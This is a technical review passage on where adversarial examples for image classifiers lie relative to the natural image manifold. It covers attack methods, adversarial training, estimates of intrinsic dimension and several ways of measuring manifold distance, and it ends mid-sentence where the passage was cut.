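# How far adversarial examples lie from the natural image manifold, and what that distance says about robustness

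## Adversarial examples and the manifold of natural images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a classifier mislabel it, without changing its true label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they altered photographs so faintly that people could hardly see the difference. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich.

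An image is a long list of numbers, and almost every list of that length looks like television static. The natural image manifold is the thin, curved part of the space of all such lists that pictures of real things occupy. Adversarial examples for ordinarily trained classifiers mostly lie off this manifold. Those for classifiers trained on adversarial examples lie closer to it and look more like real images.

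### Classifiers and their gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, written as a vector of $n$ pixel values, and returns one of $k$ labels. In a neural network, the function depends on parameters $\theta$, often millions of them. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss.

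The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises, with the parameters held fixed (one can also take the gradient of a class score). It has one number per pixel value, so one can display it as a picture. For ordinary networks the picture tends to look like noise. When people can recognise features of the object or class in it, researchers call the gradients perceptually aligned.

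### Norms and budgets

The perturbation is the change to the image, $\delta = x' - x$. Its size depends on the norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest size of $\delta$ allowed in an attack.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers, which image files store in whole steps from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 rescales them to between 0 and 1. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, about 0.031, which allows every number to move up or down by up to eight steps. If all of them move that far, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of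 0.5, an attacker could move every number by little more than two steps, or move a single number by half its range.

A perturbation budget can't be interpreted without the pixel scale. Szegedy and colleagues kept pixels in [0, 1], whereas the image experiments in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) use [-1, 1]. The same change is twice as large on the wider scale, so 8/255 becomes 16/255. The same issue arises in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fooled a network with a budget of 0.007, which they equated with the smallest step of an 8-bit image. That step is 0.0039 on [0, 1], so their figure fits a scale about two units wide.

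Researchers also assume that any change within the budget leaves the true label the same, and nobody checks this image by image. The assumption is harmless for small budgets but needs justification for large ones. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues justified allowing changes of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by arguing that each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits.

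### Finding adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a network give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$, minimising $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$ and to $x+r$ remaining a valid image. On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

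Goodfellow and colleagues explained why with a linear model, which scores an image by a weighted sum $w^\top x$. Moving each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 numbers and a budget of 8/255, the score shifts by about 96 times the average weight, though no pixel value has moved visibly. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and proposed a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

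$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ that increases the loss. Under $\ell_\infty$ the step is $\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient; under $\ell_2$ it is $\alpha$ times the gradient divided by its length.
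4. If the point has left the budget, bring it back to the nearest permitted point, and clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

The "projected" in PGD refers to step 4, which projects the image back into a ball or box around the original, not onto the image manifold. Nothing in the procedure steers the result toward natural-looking images.

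The loss surface could have many peaks, and PGD might stop at a poor one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

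### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean images and fast-gradient-sign examples. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

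Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images. The $\epsilon$ in the formula is the training attack strength, which affects how far the trained network's adversarial examples lie from the manifold.

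The usual score for such a network is its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 46% against their strongest attacks. Any such figure is an upper limit because a better attack with the same budget can lower it.

### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis gives a way to distinguish a perturbation that makes a cat look a little more like a dog from one that adds faint static. The hypothesis, as stated in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025), is that data such as images lie on "unknown low-dimensional submanifolds" of the space that contains them. A $d$-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like ordinary $d$-dimensional space when one zooms in far enough, as the surface of the Earth looks flat from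 the ground. The intrinsic dimension, $d$, is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary and remain a plausible image.

The tangent space at an image is the flat $d$-dimensional space that best matches the manifold there. Small steps within it might turn the object, thicken a stroke or change the lighting. Any perturbation splits uniquely into a part along the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it:

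$$\delta = \delta_{\text{on}} + \delta_{\text{off}}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 = \|\delta_{\text{on}}\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{\text{off}}\|_2^2.$$

The off-manifold share of a perturbation is $\|\delta_{\text{off}}\|_2 / \|\delta\|_2$. The squared lengths of the on-manifold and off-manifold parts add up to the squared length of the whole, so a perturbation that is 99% off-manifold still has an on-manifold part 14% as long as the whole. The distance to the manifold is the Euclidean distance from the altered image to its projection, which is ideally the nearest point on the manifold. If the original image is on the manifold and the perturbation is small, this distance is about $\|\delta_{\text{off}}\|_2$. For larger perturbations, the manifold curves away from its tangent space and the approximation becomes less accurate.

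*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons to believe that natural images lie near a manifold, crediting both to an earlier textbook. First, small changes in contrast or brightness turn any image into a close neighbour, so images are locally connected. Second, pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful picture, so images are concentrated in a tiny part of pixel space.

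### How many dimensions natural images have

Pope and colleagues also estimated the dimension from distances between images. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours; on a surface it quadruples it; in $d$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^d$. If one looks at the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, and $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th of them, the estimate at $x$ is

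$$\hat{d}(x) = \frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})},$$

which they averaged over the dataset by way of the inverses. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers each, they got between 26 and 43, depending on $k$. As a check they had a generative network produce dog pictures with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten.

Ten degrees of freedom is an easy case, though. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) built synthetic images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, and the nearest-neighbour method estimated 35 to 40. Their alternative uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the direction that removes noise is perpendicular to it, so they can count the independent perpendicular directions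 and subtract that count from the total number of dimensions. This method estimated 98 for the same images. On MNIST, it estimated 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas the nearest-neighbour method estimates 13 or 14 for the whole dataset.

The larger estimates of intrinsic dimension also have problems. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found that the method of Stanczuk and colleagues, with its published settings, returned nearly the full dimension of the space on their synthetic tests. Their own diffusion-based estimator did better on those tests and estimated MNIST's dimension at about 130, but its results on images depend strongly on the type of network used. The newest nearest-neighbour estimates are also less stable than they look. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise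 calibration of distance and angle*, estimated the dimension of single classes with several variants of one method. For ImageNet koalas, evening out the contrast between photographs raised one variant's estimate from 25 to 72.

| Images | Estimated dimension | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 numbers) | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues | neighbour distances |
| MNIST, by digit | 66–152 | Stanczuk and colleagues | diffusion model |
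| MNIST, average | about 130 | Kamkari and colleagues | diffusion model |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 numbers) | 13–26 | Pope and colleagues | neighbour distances |
| CIFAR-10, birds and cats | 16–34 | Huang and colleagues | neighbour distances, mostly with angles |
| ImageNet (150,528 numbers) | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues | neighbour distances |
| ImageNet, koalas and butterflies | 21–59 | Huang and colleagues | neighbour distances, mostly with angles |

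Estimates of the manifold's dimension differ by about a factor of ten on MNIST, but a difference of that size has little effect on the off-manifold share of a random perturbation. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has 26 dimensions, a perturbation in a purely random direction has an off-manifold share of about $\sqrt{1 - 26/3072}$, or 99.6%. If it has 260, the share is still about 96%. Almost every direction leads off the manifold in either case, so a very high off-manifold share is not by itself evidence that an attack is biased toward leaving the manifold.

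The manifold of natural images is a model of the data that nobody has observed directly, so every measured distance to it is a distance to an estimate. Pope and colleagues concede that one cannot be sure a dataset resembles a sample from a manifold at all. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) uses generated images of controlled dimension in its experiments because the dimension of natural images is difficult to estimate. A dataset may not even have a single well-defined dimension, since the estimate can change with scale. When Kamkari and colleagues ran their estimator on points from the surface of a thin doughnut, they got two dimensions at a fine scale and one at a coarse scale, where the doughnut looks like a ring.

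### From pockets to off-manifold examples

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold "represented by the network", rather than in the manifold of natural images. Their point was that random sampling around an image would rarely find one. Serban, Poll and Visser's survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats the phrase but places the pockets in the "data manifold". That change puts the examples on the manifold of natural images, which is nearly the opposite of the later view that they lie off it.

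Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake at points with low probability in the data distribution. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin proposed that the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier's label changes) lies close to the data manifold but at a tilt, so a short step off the manifold can cross the boundary. Others built detectors on the assumption that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than natural images. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that evaded such detectors.

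Gilmer and colleagues directly challenged the claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Working with synthetic data of known shape, they found that once a classifier had even a slight test error, most correctly classified points lay near a misclassified point from the data distribution. On their account, adversarial examples can be found without leaving the manifold. Serban and colleagues agreed with the objection in 2018, writing that no study had provided sufficient evidence for the off-manifold claim.

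Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), measured how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold, including on a set of letter images whose manifold they knew exactly. Ordinary adversarial examples lay off the manifold. When they restricted the search to the manifold, they still found adversarial examples, but these were meaningful changes to the image. These findings are compatible with the result of Gilmer and colleagues, since errors also exist on the manifold even though an unrestricted attack usually leaves it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) treats the low-dimensional manifold as a well-known fact and builds a theory of decision boundaries on it.

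Kim, Seo and Jeon proposed in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the manifold, and found this on every dataset they tried. They suggested this is why these networks have more readable input gradients. They reasoned that the gradient is essentially the difference between the original image and the adversarial one, so if both look like real images, the difference should make sense to a person.

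Each step in this attractive argument needs its own test. We need to know where adversarial examples lie after allowing for errors in the estimated manifold, what adversarial training changes, and which of its settings matter. The hardest question is whether closeness to the manifold explains why these classifiers resist attack and have readable gradients, or whether adversarial training produces all of these effects in some other way.

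## How distance from the manifold is measured

Measuring how far an altered image $x'$ lies from the manifold requires its projection $\pi(x')$, the nearest point on the manifold. Methods differ in how they estimate the manifold and how thoroughly they search for that point. Some measure only the direction of a perturbation, and others use a probability instead of a distance.

### Distance, length and direction

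For a small perturbation, the distance is about $\|\delta_{\text{off}}\|_2$, and exactly that if the manifold is flat around the original image $x$. Every nearby point on the manifold is then $x + t$, with $t$ in the tangent space. The squared distance from $x' = x + \delta$ to such a point is

$$\|\delta - t\|_2^2 = \|\delta_{\text{on}} - t\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{\text{off}}\|_2^2,$$

because $\delta_{\text{on}} - t$ lies in the tangent space and $\delta_{\text{off}}$ is perpendicular to it. The choice of $t$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $t = \delta_{\text{on}}$. The projection is therefore $x + \delta_{\text{on}}$, and

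$$\text{distance} = \|\delta_{\text{off}}\|_2 = \text{length of the perturbation} \times \text{off-manifold share}.$$

An adversarial example can be closer to the manifold because its perturbation is shorter or because a smaller share of the perturbation points off the manifold. For example, a perturbation of length 2 with an off-manifold share of 0.98 ends 1.96 from the manifold. Halving its length halves the distance but leaves its direction just as unnatural. Keeping the length at 2 and lowering the share to 0.49 also halves the distance, but now most of the change runs along the manifold. Only the second case suggests that the classifier responds to more natural features.

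Which of these a study detects depends on when its attack stops. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele stopped as soon as the label changed, so the perturbation's length depends on how far away the decision boundary is. Suppose an ordinary network is fooled by a perturbation of length 0.2 with a share of 0.98, and an adversarially trained one by a perturbation of length 1 with a share of 0.8. The second network's adversarial example lies four times as far from the manifold (0.8 against about 0.2), although its perturbation is better aligned with the manifold. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon gave the attack the same $\ell_2$ budget of 12 against every network, with pixels scaled to [-1, 1]. PGD tends to use its whole budget, so their perturbations have similar lengths and differ in distance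 mostly because of their direction.

On CIFAR-10, however, a budget of 12 allows a typical change of about 28 of the 255 steps in every pixel value, and the manifold may not be flat over so large a range. On a circle of radius $R$, a step of length $t$ along the tangent ends roughly $t^2/2R$ outside the circle, so even a perturbation with an off-manifold share of zero can leave a curved manifold. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) expect image manifolds to be quite smooth, but they rely on a study of generative models, not on natural images directly.

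### What a random direction scores

Since almost every direction leads off the manifold, an off-manifold share needs a chance baseline for comparison. A random direction in $d$ dimensions spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over any $d$ perpendicular axes. If $k$ of those axes span the tangent space, the on-manifold part gets a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length. The expected shares are therefore about

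$$\text{on-manifold: } \sqrt{k/d}, \qquad \text{off-manifold: } \sqrt{1 - k/d}.$$

For CIFAR-10 with a 128-dimensional tangent space, the off-manifold share of a random direction is $\sqrt{1 - 128/3072}$, or about 0.98. Because there are so many dimensions, almost every random direction has a share between 0.97 and 0.99.

On-manifold shares are often easier to compare, because when the off-manifold share falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, the on-manifold share rises from 0.20 to 0.31.

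### Searching a known generator

The cleanest way to measure the distance is to make the images oneself. Stutz and colleagues did this for their letter images, called FONTS, which show A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Their generator shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter. Six numbers control these changes, and together with the typeface and the letter they form the image's latent code $z$. The generator is differentiable, so a computer can search for the code whose image is nearest to the adversarial example:

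$$\tilde z = \arg\min_z \|\mathrm{dec}(z) - x'\|_2^2, \qquad \pi(x') = \mathrm{dec}(\tilde z).$$

Stutz, Hein and Schiele report in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that they used 100 steps of gradient descent and that more steps did not help. They kept the typeface and letter fixed during the search and allowed only valid values of the six numbers.

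The manifold here is exact, but the search can still miss the nearest point. It may stop at a code that is only better than its neighbours, and it doesn't cover other typefaces, one of which might contain a closer image. Both problems can only make the measured distance too large. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) likewise states that a distance found by optimisation is only an upper bound on the true one, though for a different set, the images that a network confidently assigns to a class.

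Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a second dataset of this kind, called Squiggles, which contains drawings of curves that either cross themselves or don't. Their program can also recompute the true label after any change to the latent code, so they don't have to assume that a small change preserves the label. They used artificial images because it is hard to decide whether a natural image is on the manifold. Lenses distort photographs in different ways and compression leaves marks, so a faint irregularity doesn't prove that an image is unnatural. But letters and squiggles are much simpler than photographs, so results on them may not carry over.

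### Projecting with a VAE-GAN

For real photographs, researchers have to learn the generator from data. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from the code. A VAE-GAN is an autoencoder whose codes roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Its decoder is also trained to produce images that a third network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while the discriminator is trained to tell generated images from real ones. The set of all images the decoder can produce is the estimate of the manifold.

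Kim, Seo and Jeon trained one VAE-GAN per dataset, with codes of 10 numbers for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. They passed each image through both halves and measured what changed:

$$\pi(x') = \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x')), \qquad d_\pi(x') = \|x' - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x'))\|_2.$$

Projecting an image with an encoder takes a single pass through the network, but the encoder is not guaranteed to pick the nearest point on the manifold. It is trained only on clean images, so it has to extrapolate to adversarial ones. Its training also penalises the sum of absolute pixel differences, whereas the reported distance is Euclidean. If the encoder picks a point that isn't the nearest, the measured distance is too large, as it is when a search fails to find the nearest point.

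Instead of using the encoder's code, one can search for the best code, as with a known generator. Kim, Seo and Jeon mention in a footnote that this led to the same results, which is good evidence that their findings don't depend on the encoder's choice of point. The agreement doesn't show that the manifold is right, because both versions use the same decoder and its errors affect both.

Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class and used these networks to create adversarial examples on the manifold. Many of the random samples they show from the networks look realistic, but some are malformed. When a decoder can produce things that are not real letters, an unnatural image can get a distance near zero. A decoder can also fail to produce some real letters, and a natural image can then get a large distance.

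### The span of nearest neighbours

Another option is to skip the generator and use the data directly. For EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, Stutz and colleagues took the 50 images nearest to the adversarial example, subtracted the original image $x$ from each, and treated the span of the 50 differences as the local manifold. If these differences are the columns of a matrix $X$, least squares finds the combination that best reproduces the perturbation:

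$$\beta^* = \arg\min_\beta \|X\beta - \delta\|_2^2.$$

The distance is the length of what remains of the perturbation after projection, $\|\delta - X\beta^*\|_2$. They projected the perturbation rather than the whole adversarial image because the perturbation is so short that the projections of the original and adversarial images would almost coincide. The method therefore requires the original image, and they point out that nobody could use it to detect attacks.

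Centring the neighbours on $x$ places the original image on the manifold by construction, so its distance is zero. As a check, Stutz and colleagues also centred the neighbours on their average, which does not guarantee a zero distance for the original image, and could still clearly separate adversarial examples from clean test images.

The span is a crude estimate, as they acknowledge. It has up to 50 dimensions whatever the manifold's true dimension is, and if the neighbours are far apart it cuts straight through a curved manifold instead of following it. With 50 dimensions out of 784, the off-manifold part of a random perturbation has about 0.97 of the perturbation's length, so random noise would also give a distance almost equal to that length.

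### The top principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a dataset varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on. The top $k$ directions, stored as the columns of a matrix $V$, give a flat estimate of the whole manifold. The distance of an image $x'$ from this estimate is $\|(I - VV^\top)(x' - \bar x)\|_2$, where $\bar x$ is the average image.

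Distance from a PCA subspace is quick to compute and needs no neural network, but a single flat space fits a curved manifold badly. Points on a circle have one degree of freedom, yet they vary equally along two perpendicular directions. Keeping both directions gives a distance of zero even to points in the plane that are off the circle, while keeping only one gives most points on the circle a positive distance. For images, the discarded low-variance components also contain fine detail found in real photographs, so a change along them doesn't necessarily move an image off the manifold.

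*GeoDetect* (2026) examines embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents its inputs, in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. After an attack, more of an embedding's squared length lay in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. This does not establish that the altered photographs were off the manifold in pixel space, because a network can turn any kind of pixel change into an unusual embedding.

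### The tangent space of an autoencoder

If only the direction of a perturbation or gradient matters, one can estimate the tangent space and ignore the distance. A decoder that maps a code of $k$ numbers to an image provides the tangent space directly. Each of the $k$ columns of its Jacobian $J$ describes how the image changes as one number in the code increases, and together the columns span the tangent space at that image.

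The projection of a vector $v$ onto the tangent space is $UU^\top v$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of $J$. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, compute $U$ with a singular value decomposition of $J$. Multiplying $v$ by $JJ^\top$ instead also gives a vector in the tangent space, but its length is usually wrong. For example, if the decoder takes a single code number and the only column of $J$ has length 2, $JJ^\top$ makes the on-manifold part of any vector four times too long.

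In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) report a vector's on-manifold share, the fraction of its length that lies in the tangent space, $\|UU^\top v\|_2 / \|v\|_2$. Srinivas and colleagues instead define alignment by the square of the off-manifold share. A gradient with an on-manifold share of 0.6 has an off-manifold share of 0.8, which squares to 0.64, so the same gradient can look quite different in the two papers.

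Real images don't lie exactly on a decoder's manifold, so Bordt and colleagues replaced them with images that do. For MNIST, they sampled new digits from the decoder and trained the classifier on those, so they knew the manifold exactly. For CIFAR-10, they passed the original photographs through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions, with the original labels, as the new dataset.

A short code can't reproduce detailed photographs, but a very long one makes the measure meaningless. If $k = d$, the tangent space is the whole of pixel space, and every vector has an on-manifold share of 1. Bordt and colleagues note that the best autoencoders of this type need codes nearly as large as the images.

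| Estimate | $k$ | $d$ | Random on-manifold share | Random off-manifold share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, nearest neighbours (Stutz and colleagues) | 50 | 784 | 0.25 | 0.968 |
| MNIST, 32 × 32 (Bordt and colleagues) | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| MNIST, enlarged to 256 × 256 (Bordt and colleagues) | 10 | 65,536 | 0.012 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 (Bordt and colleagues) | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.976 |
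| CIFAR-10 (Srinivas and colleagues) | 128 | 3,072 | 0.20 | 0.979 |

The two MNIST rows show why shares from different datasets are hard to compare. Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same digits by interpolation, which leaves the manifold's structure and its ten dimensions unchanged, but the gradients' on-manifold shares still fell, along with the chance baseline. The baseline can also change the interpretation of a result. Peng and colleagues measured the gradients of two ordinary face-recognition networks and found average on-manifold shares of about 0.15 and 0.18, only marginally above chance.

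### Likelihoods

Some generative models assign a probability to every image, so researchers can measure how probable an adversarial example is instead of how far it lies from the manifold. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) did this in *PixelDefend* using PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to an image's pixel values yields the probability of the whole image. They trained the network on clean CIFAR-10 images and counted how many training images were no more probable than a given test image. If the count is very low, the test image probably doesn't come from the same distribution as the training images.

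Adversarial examples with a budget of 8/255 typically scored several orders of magnitude below clean images. Small differences per number can produce a gap this large because probabilities multiply over 3,072 numbers. An average loss of 0.01 bits per number makes an image more than a billion times less probable.

Random perturbations of the same maximum size as the adversarial ones also lowered the probability the model assigned to images, though they reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. So a low likelihood shows that an image has been perturbed, but not whether the perturbation is adversarial. Likelihood falls both when an image leaves the manifold and when it moves along the manifold toward something real but rare. If the data lay exactly on a thin manifold, every point off it would have a probability density of zero, regardless of its distance. The model assigns these points graded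 values because it is smooth.

### Scores from diffusion models

The score of an image is the gradient of the log-probability density with respect to its pixels, so it points toward more probable images. A diffusion model learns the scores of images blurred with random noise. If the noise has variance $h$, and the image is close to the manifold, then

$$s(x') \approx -\frac{x' - \pi(x')}{h} + \text{terms that stay bounded as } h \text{ shrinks}.$$

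Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, prove this for smooth manifolds. When $h$ is small, the first term dominates, so $h$ times the length of the score is approximately the distance to the manifold, and $x' + h\,s(x')$ is approximately the projection. The diffusion model returns this second quantity when it denoises $x'$, so the distance is about how far one denoising step moves the image. Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Landing with the Score*, show that the derivatives of this step also give the projection onto the tangent space. In principle, one diffusion model can therefore provide both the distance and the off-manifold share, though they tested the idea on standard optimisation problems and vehicle trajectories, not photographs.

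The formula requires that $x'$ have only one nearest point on the manifold. The largest distance within which this always holds is called the reach. A circle's reach is its radius, since the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Nobody knows the reach of the natural image manifold.

The remaining terms in the formula can also interfere. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) shows that when the data lie in a flat subspace, the score splits exactly into a perpendicular part, whose length is the distance divided by $h$, and a part along the subspace that pulls the image toward more typical ones. The length of the whole score includes both parts. Stanczuk and colleagues observe that on curved manifolds, small components along the manifold remain at any practical noise level.

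The main practical difficulty is choosing the noise level. With too much noise, the model projects onto a smoothed version of the manifold, as *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) shows on a doughnut-shaped surface. Srinivas and colleagues used noise with standard deviation 0.5 to compare scores with gradients on CIFAR-10. Such noise has a typical length of $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 28. A perturbation using the full 8/255 budget has a length of only 1.74, or 3.5 if pixels run from -1 to 1, so it is much smaller than the errors the model has learned to correct at that noise level.

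The score's length also depends strongly on the noise level. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) built their model in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* around the observation that this length is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation. This follows from the formula because a noisy image lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the manifold, and dividing that distance by $h = \sigma^2$ leaves $\sqrt{d}/\sigma$. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) concludes that the score's length at a single noise level is too sensitive to separate natural from adversarial images completely.

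*Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2026) proves that a full denoising run can end exactly on the manifold even when the learned score has a large relative error. This gives only limited reassurance about measured distances, because the run need not end at the point on the manifold nearest the starting image. If a single denoising step is used to measure distance instead, a 20% error in the length of the score causes a 20% error in the distance.

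### Reconstruction error and perceptual distance

Learned generators have a further problem, which is that clean images also have a non-zero distance. A decoder can't reproduce every hair and leaf, so even an untouched photograph differs from its reconstruction. Let $r = x - \pi(x)$ be this reconstruction error. If the perturbation barely changes the projection, the measured distance of the adversarial example satisfies

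$$\|x' - \pi(x)\|_2^2 = \|r\|_2^2 + 2\,r^\top\delta + \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Suppose the clean image is at distance 5 from the manifold and the perturbation has length 1. If the perturbation is perpendicular to the line from the manifold to the image, the distance rises only to $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. The absolute distance mostly reflects the decoder, so it helps that Kim, Seo and Jeon plotted the distances of clean test images alongside those of adversarial examples.

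Comparing two classifiers on the same images is safer, because the reconstruction error is the same for both, but the middle term can still distort the comparison. If a perturbation removes detail that the decoder can't reproduce, $r^\top\delta$ is negative, and the altered image can score as closer to the manifold than the original. A perturbation that slightly blurs a photograph could therefore look "on-manifold" only because the decoder produces blurry images. Ruling this out would require checking that the result holds for an estimate with different weaknesses, such as one based on nearest neighbours or a known generator.

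Euclidean distance is a poor guide to what people see. Brightening every pixel value by 8/255 and adding static of the same strength change an image by the same distance, but only the brightening looks like an ordinary change in the photograph. If a decoder places a sharp black-and-white edge one pixel away from its true position, the squared error is four times as large as if the affected pixels were mid-grey. The measured distance for real images can therefore be larger with a decoder that produces more realistic pictures.

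LPIPS is a perceptual measure that compares two images by the activity they cause inside AlexNet, and it matches human judgements well. Srinivas and colleagues used it to compare gradients with scores. But AlexNet is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples, so using LPIPS to measure their distance from the manifold would make the measurement partly subject to the same vulnerability.

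## Where adversarial examples lie

The most direct evidence comes from images whose manifold researchers built. There, adversarial examples for classifiers trained in the ordinary way lie off the manifold, and their perturbations are almost perpendicular to it. Classifiers also make errors on the manifold, but an attacker has to search for them deliberately.

### Attacks on letters with a known manifold

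In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained small convolutional networks on FONTS, their set of computer-drawn letters. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, using five restarts per image and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on pixels in [0, 1]. This budget is nearly ten times the 8/255 common for photographs. It allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, but the attack stopped at the first wrong label, so most were far smaller.

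For each of the 4,377 adversarial letters this produced, they searched for the nearest letter on the manifold. The search almost always returned the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about the length of the perturbation. Shifting, shearing, scaling or rotating the original letter brought it no closer to the adversarial image, so almost none of the perturbation lay along the manifold.

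A random perturbation would also point almost entirely off the manifold. With the typeface and letter fixed, the FONTS manifold has six dimensions in a space of 784, so a random direction has an off-manifold share of $\sqrt{1 - 6/784}$, or 0.996. The experiment shows that the adversarial letters are off the manifold, but not that the attack moves them farther off it than a random perturbation of the same length would. Even a perturbation with an on-manifold share of 0.2, more than twice the chance level of 0.09, would end at a distance from the manifold equal to 98% of its length.

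The results were similar on EMNIST's handwritten characters, where Stutz and colleagues used the span of 50 nearest neighbours as the manifold. This is to be expected on EMNIST because some background pixels are always black, so an attack that changes them produces an image that could not have come from the dataset. They also found that adversarial examples lie off the manifold on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. They repeated the test on FONTS and EMNIST with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation of small $\ell_2$ length. Its adversarial examples also left the manifold, so the finding doesn't depend on the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

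### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An attack that stays on the manifold could turn a 5 into a real 6, and the classifier would then be right to change its label. To exclude such cases, Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image $\tilde x$ for which

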